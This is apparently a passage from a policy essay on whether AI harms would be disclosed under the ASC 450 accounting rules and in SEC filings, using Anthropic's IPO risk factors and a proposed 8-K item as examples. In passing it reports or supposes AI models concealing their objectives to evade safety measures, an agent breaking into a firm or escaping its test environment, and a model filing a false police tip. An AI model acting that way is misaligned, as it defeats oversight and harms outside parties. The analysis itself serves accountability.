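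But these admissions give no dates, counts or costs, so an investor can't tell whether people got around the safeguards ten times or ten thousand. Other admissions are vague about who was involved. Anthropic writes that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with the help of AI, which leaves open whether they used Claude. These statements are honest enough for a list of risks, but a note under ASC 450 would need to describe the nature of each matter and estimate the loss.

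Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic is telling investors that it may understand its main risk less well over time. Lawsuit disclosure has no counterpart to this warning, because a defendant's lawyers usually understand a case better as it goes on.

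Readers disagreed about the tone. Nolan called the risks perhaps the wildest any company had disclosed while preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary. The text partly supports him, since the key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and includes no odds.

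Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. On Deloitte's reading of the likelihood bands, a lawsuit that Anthropic had the same chance of losing would be a reasonably possible loss, and Anthropic would have to describe it and estimate the cost. The company doesn't have to include a note on human extinction in its accounts, because no past event has made it liable for that and no one would survive to claim damages.

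A large loss reached the accounts although it harmed nobody. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because its rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued, which investors had in effect already converted into shares.

### Four events under ASC 450

The table covers four events at a developer with Anthropic's resources. For each, managers would ask whether something has already happened that could make the company liable, whether anyone has made a claim or probably will, whether a loss is at least reasonably possible, and whether the loss would be material.

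| Event | Possible liability already exists | Claim made or likely | Loss reasonably possible | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors sue over hundreds of thousands of books | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accrual or note |
| A family sues over a death linked to a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely, for one suit | Drops out on size |
| An agent breaks into a company that does not sue | Yes | No | – | – | Drops out for lack of a claim |
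| Testers find dangerous behaviour before any harm | No | – | – | – | Drops out at once |

In *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google*, a family's lawyers alleged that a chatbot's messages had encouraged a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 the court let the case proceed, with claims of wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, 2025). After such a ruling, a defendant can hardly call the loss remote.

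Even so, the size of the case did not require either defendant to mention it in its accounts. Character.AI was a private company with no duty to publish accounts. Google's parent, Alphabet, has more than $400 billion in assets, so the auditors' rule of thumb would let it ignore any loss below $2 billion. A developer with $131 billion in assets could lose 65 such suits at $10 million each and stay below its own threshold. Companies do report large groups of similar claims, as Johnson & Johnson did with talcum powder, but on this arithmetic a pattern of deaths would appear in the accounts only after dozens of families had sued.

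Whether the developer must disclose the break-in depends largely on whether the victim knows who did it. If the victim doesn't know, the developer has to disclose only if the victim will probably find out and make a claim. The developer's silence makes that less likely, because a note in the accounts would tell the victim whom to sue. If the victim knows but prefers not to sue, the chance of a claim shrinks every month until it is remote.

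The law on such claims is unsettled. Anthropic told investors that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. Those limits would not protect a developer from a stranger whose servers an agent has broken into, because the stranger has signed no contract. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, Free Press Journal reports. On that view, a developer whose agent escapes during the developer's own test would find it hard to blame anyone else, though someone would still have to bring the claim.

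The dangerous behaviour found in testing resembles the fleet of vehicles in the first section, because a company can't accrue for harm that its drivers or its model have yet to cause. If the developer delays the model's release, the delay will reduce sales, but readers of the accounts won't know why. The finding can still appear among the risk factors, where Anthropic discloses that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Investors were owed that warning, but ASC 450 would not have required it.

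### Where the comparison with lawsuits fails

ASC 450 covers a company's own losses, but an AI harm may fall almost entirely on other people. Suppose an agent destroys the records of 200 small firms, costing each firm $2 million, or $400 million in total. If a tenth of the firms sue and each recovers half its loss, the developer pays $20 million, which is immaterial to a company of Anthropic's size. Some harms lead to no payment. Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News. The tip may have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, but it seems unlikely to cost Anthropic any money.

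The gap between the harm and the company's loss is wider for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. A catastrophe that cost the world $10 trillion would cost the shareholders of a $1 trillion company at most a tenth of that. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty may influence how the company behaves, but it doesn't change what counts as a material loss in its accounts. AI reporting is harder than lawsuit reporting because much of the loss can fall on people outside the company, whereas a manager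 who delays news of a lawsuit works for the company that will pay.

When an AI harm has no plaintiff, reports of it are harder to check than lawsuit notes, but demanding them is easier to justify. There is no docket, so outsiders can't count what a developer left out, as Billings and colleagues did for lawsuits. But there is also no opponent to exploit the disclosure. Companies defeated FASB's drafts largely by arguing that a published estimate would raise the price of a settlement, and a developer that reports a model's deception during internal use has no settlement to protect. The objection does apply when publicity would create a plaintiff, for example by telling a hacked company whom to blame. A confidential report to the state would avoid most of that problem.

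Lawsuits also end, so Chen and colleagues could identify 850 material losses from the known sums companies had paid, then look back at what each company had told investors. Nothing similar will settle whether a model's deception "materially increased catastrophic risk" in 2026, because even a dangerous model will usually cause no catastrophe. Developers who habitually understate such risks may therefore never be caught, and those who are just bad at judging them won't learn from their mistakes.

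A developer can report what its model did without waiting for a verdict. If the law requires developers to report the conduct but not the risk, the report can be faster and more definite than a note about a lawsuit in a company's accounts, which is always partly a forecast.

Past cases help companies estimate the odds of a loss from a lawsuit, but they help very little with the odds of an AI catastrophe. In Chen and colleagues' data, 850 of 3,217 cases ended in a material loss, so a company facing a suit of that kind can start from about one in four and adjust. There have been no AI catastrophes, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose frontier models have run for five years without one. If the risk were the same every year, it could be as high as 45 percent a year and there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. Nobody could therefore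 comply with confidence with a rule that required developers to place a catastrophe in a likelihood band.

Small, frequent AI failures should be easier to report than litigation losses, because a developer can run a model on the same task thousands of times and count the failures. If an agent breaks out of its permitted environment 40 times in a million tasks, the developer knows the rate is four in 100,000. A lawyer can't know the odds of losing a trial that well, because lawsuits come one at a time and each has its own facts.

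### AI in company reports

Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis finding that 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports, and another that put the share at 46 percent for the Fortune 100. But an academic study they cite found that companies such as Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce discussed the risks only superficially. SEC staff who reviewed the filings repeatedly asked companies for more specific disclosure on AI.

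Lawsuit notes have the same weakness, but it is worse in AI reporting. Hennes found that stock phrases about discrimination suits carried information because investors could compare them with how the cases ended. A warning that AI "may produce inaccurate or harmful outputs" could appear in every annual report for ten years, and no outcome would show which companies had meant it.

Strauss and colleagues also found 7,856 current reports on Form 8-K that dealt with AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most of the news concerned deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. They used a small language model to classify the tone of the reports whose text it could read, and it rated 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

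That count is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. Companies sign many more AI contracts than they have AI accidents, so good news should outnumber bad even if nobody hides anything. A report with a negative tone may also be about disappointing sales rather than harm. The more useful finding is that Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google together filed only 56 of the reports, less than 1 percent. Few events are material to companies that large.

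### Putting AI incidents into SEC filings

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to do for AI roughly what it did for cyberattacks. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material. It would then add an item to Form 8-K requiring companies to report a material AI incident within four business days. It would also add a section to the annual report on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which suppliers it depends on. Strauss and colleagues also want more enforcement against false claims about AI, and changes to a 2012 law that made it easier for very large companies to stay private.

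Under this proposal, companies would report an AI incident based on its effect on the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of a model that a product depends on. The proposal favors this test over thresholds based on a model's abilities or computing power, which it considers arbitrary. One reason is that courts and investors already understand what it means for an event to affect a business.

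The proposal has advantages over the state laws. Reports would be public and would name the company. SEC staff read filings and can bring cases, and investors can sue over misleading filings. Most importantly, the item would cover thousands of banks, insurers and retailers that use AI, while SB 53 and the laws modeled on it cover only developers of the largest models. For example, no state law described in this report covers a lender whose model has been refusing good borrowers for a year, although its shareholders would want to know about the problem.

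For the four events in the table, though, the new item would add little. Investors would learn of the copyright suit anyway. The death claim would usually still be too small to report. The break-in would be reportable only if it materially damaged the developer's own business, for instance through lost customers or a government investigation, and the dangerous behaviour found in testing would have had no impact to report. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies track warning signs such as how often users get round a model's restrictions, but say these signs would not determine whether an event is material.

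The cyber rule is a weaker model than they suggest. They wrote in October 2025 that it "seems to have worked", and that companies now disclose incidents sooner and in a more comparable form. Debevoise's counts support the claim of faster disclosure among companies that filed. But most companies have since moved to the voluntary heading, where they can say less, and an AI item with the same test would encourage them to do the same.

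They pointed out that none of these duties would reach OpenAI or Anthropic while both were private. Anthropic has since chosen to list, which partly solves the problem. But a rule that applies only once a company chooses to list gives a developer with something to hide a reason to put off listing.

The proposal could cover more while keeping the investor's point of view. As Strauss and colleagues note, US courts judge whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size. ASC 450, by contrast, generally requires no disclosure of a remote loss, however large. Suppose testing shows that a model's behaviour adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would destroy a developer worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in June 2026. The expected loss to shareholders is $4 billion, about six times the $655 million threshold. Under the courts' test,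 the developer should tell investors about that finding even though nobody has been hurt.

No past case supports the 0.4-point estimate, and a manager who chose 0.05 points instead would get an expected loss of $500 million and could stay silent. Form 8-K already requires companies to report many other events, such as signing a major contract, without this kind of estimate. An AI item could do the same by naming the incidents and test findings that a listed developer must report.
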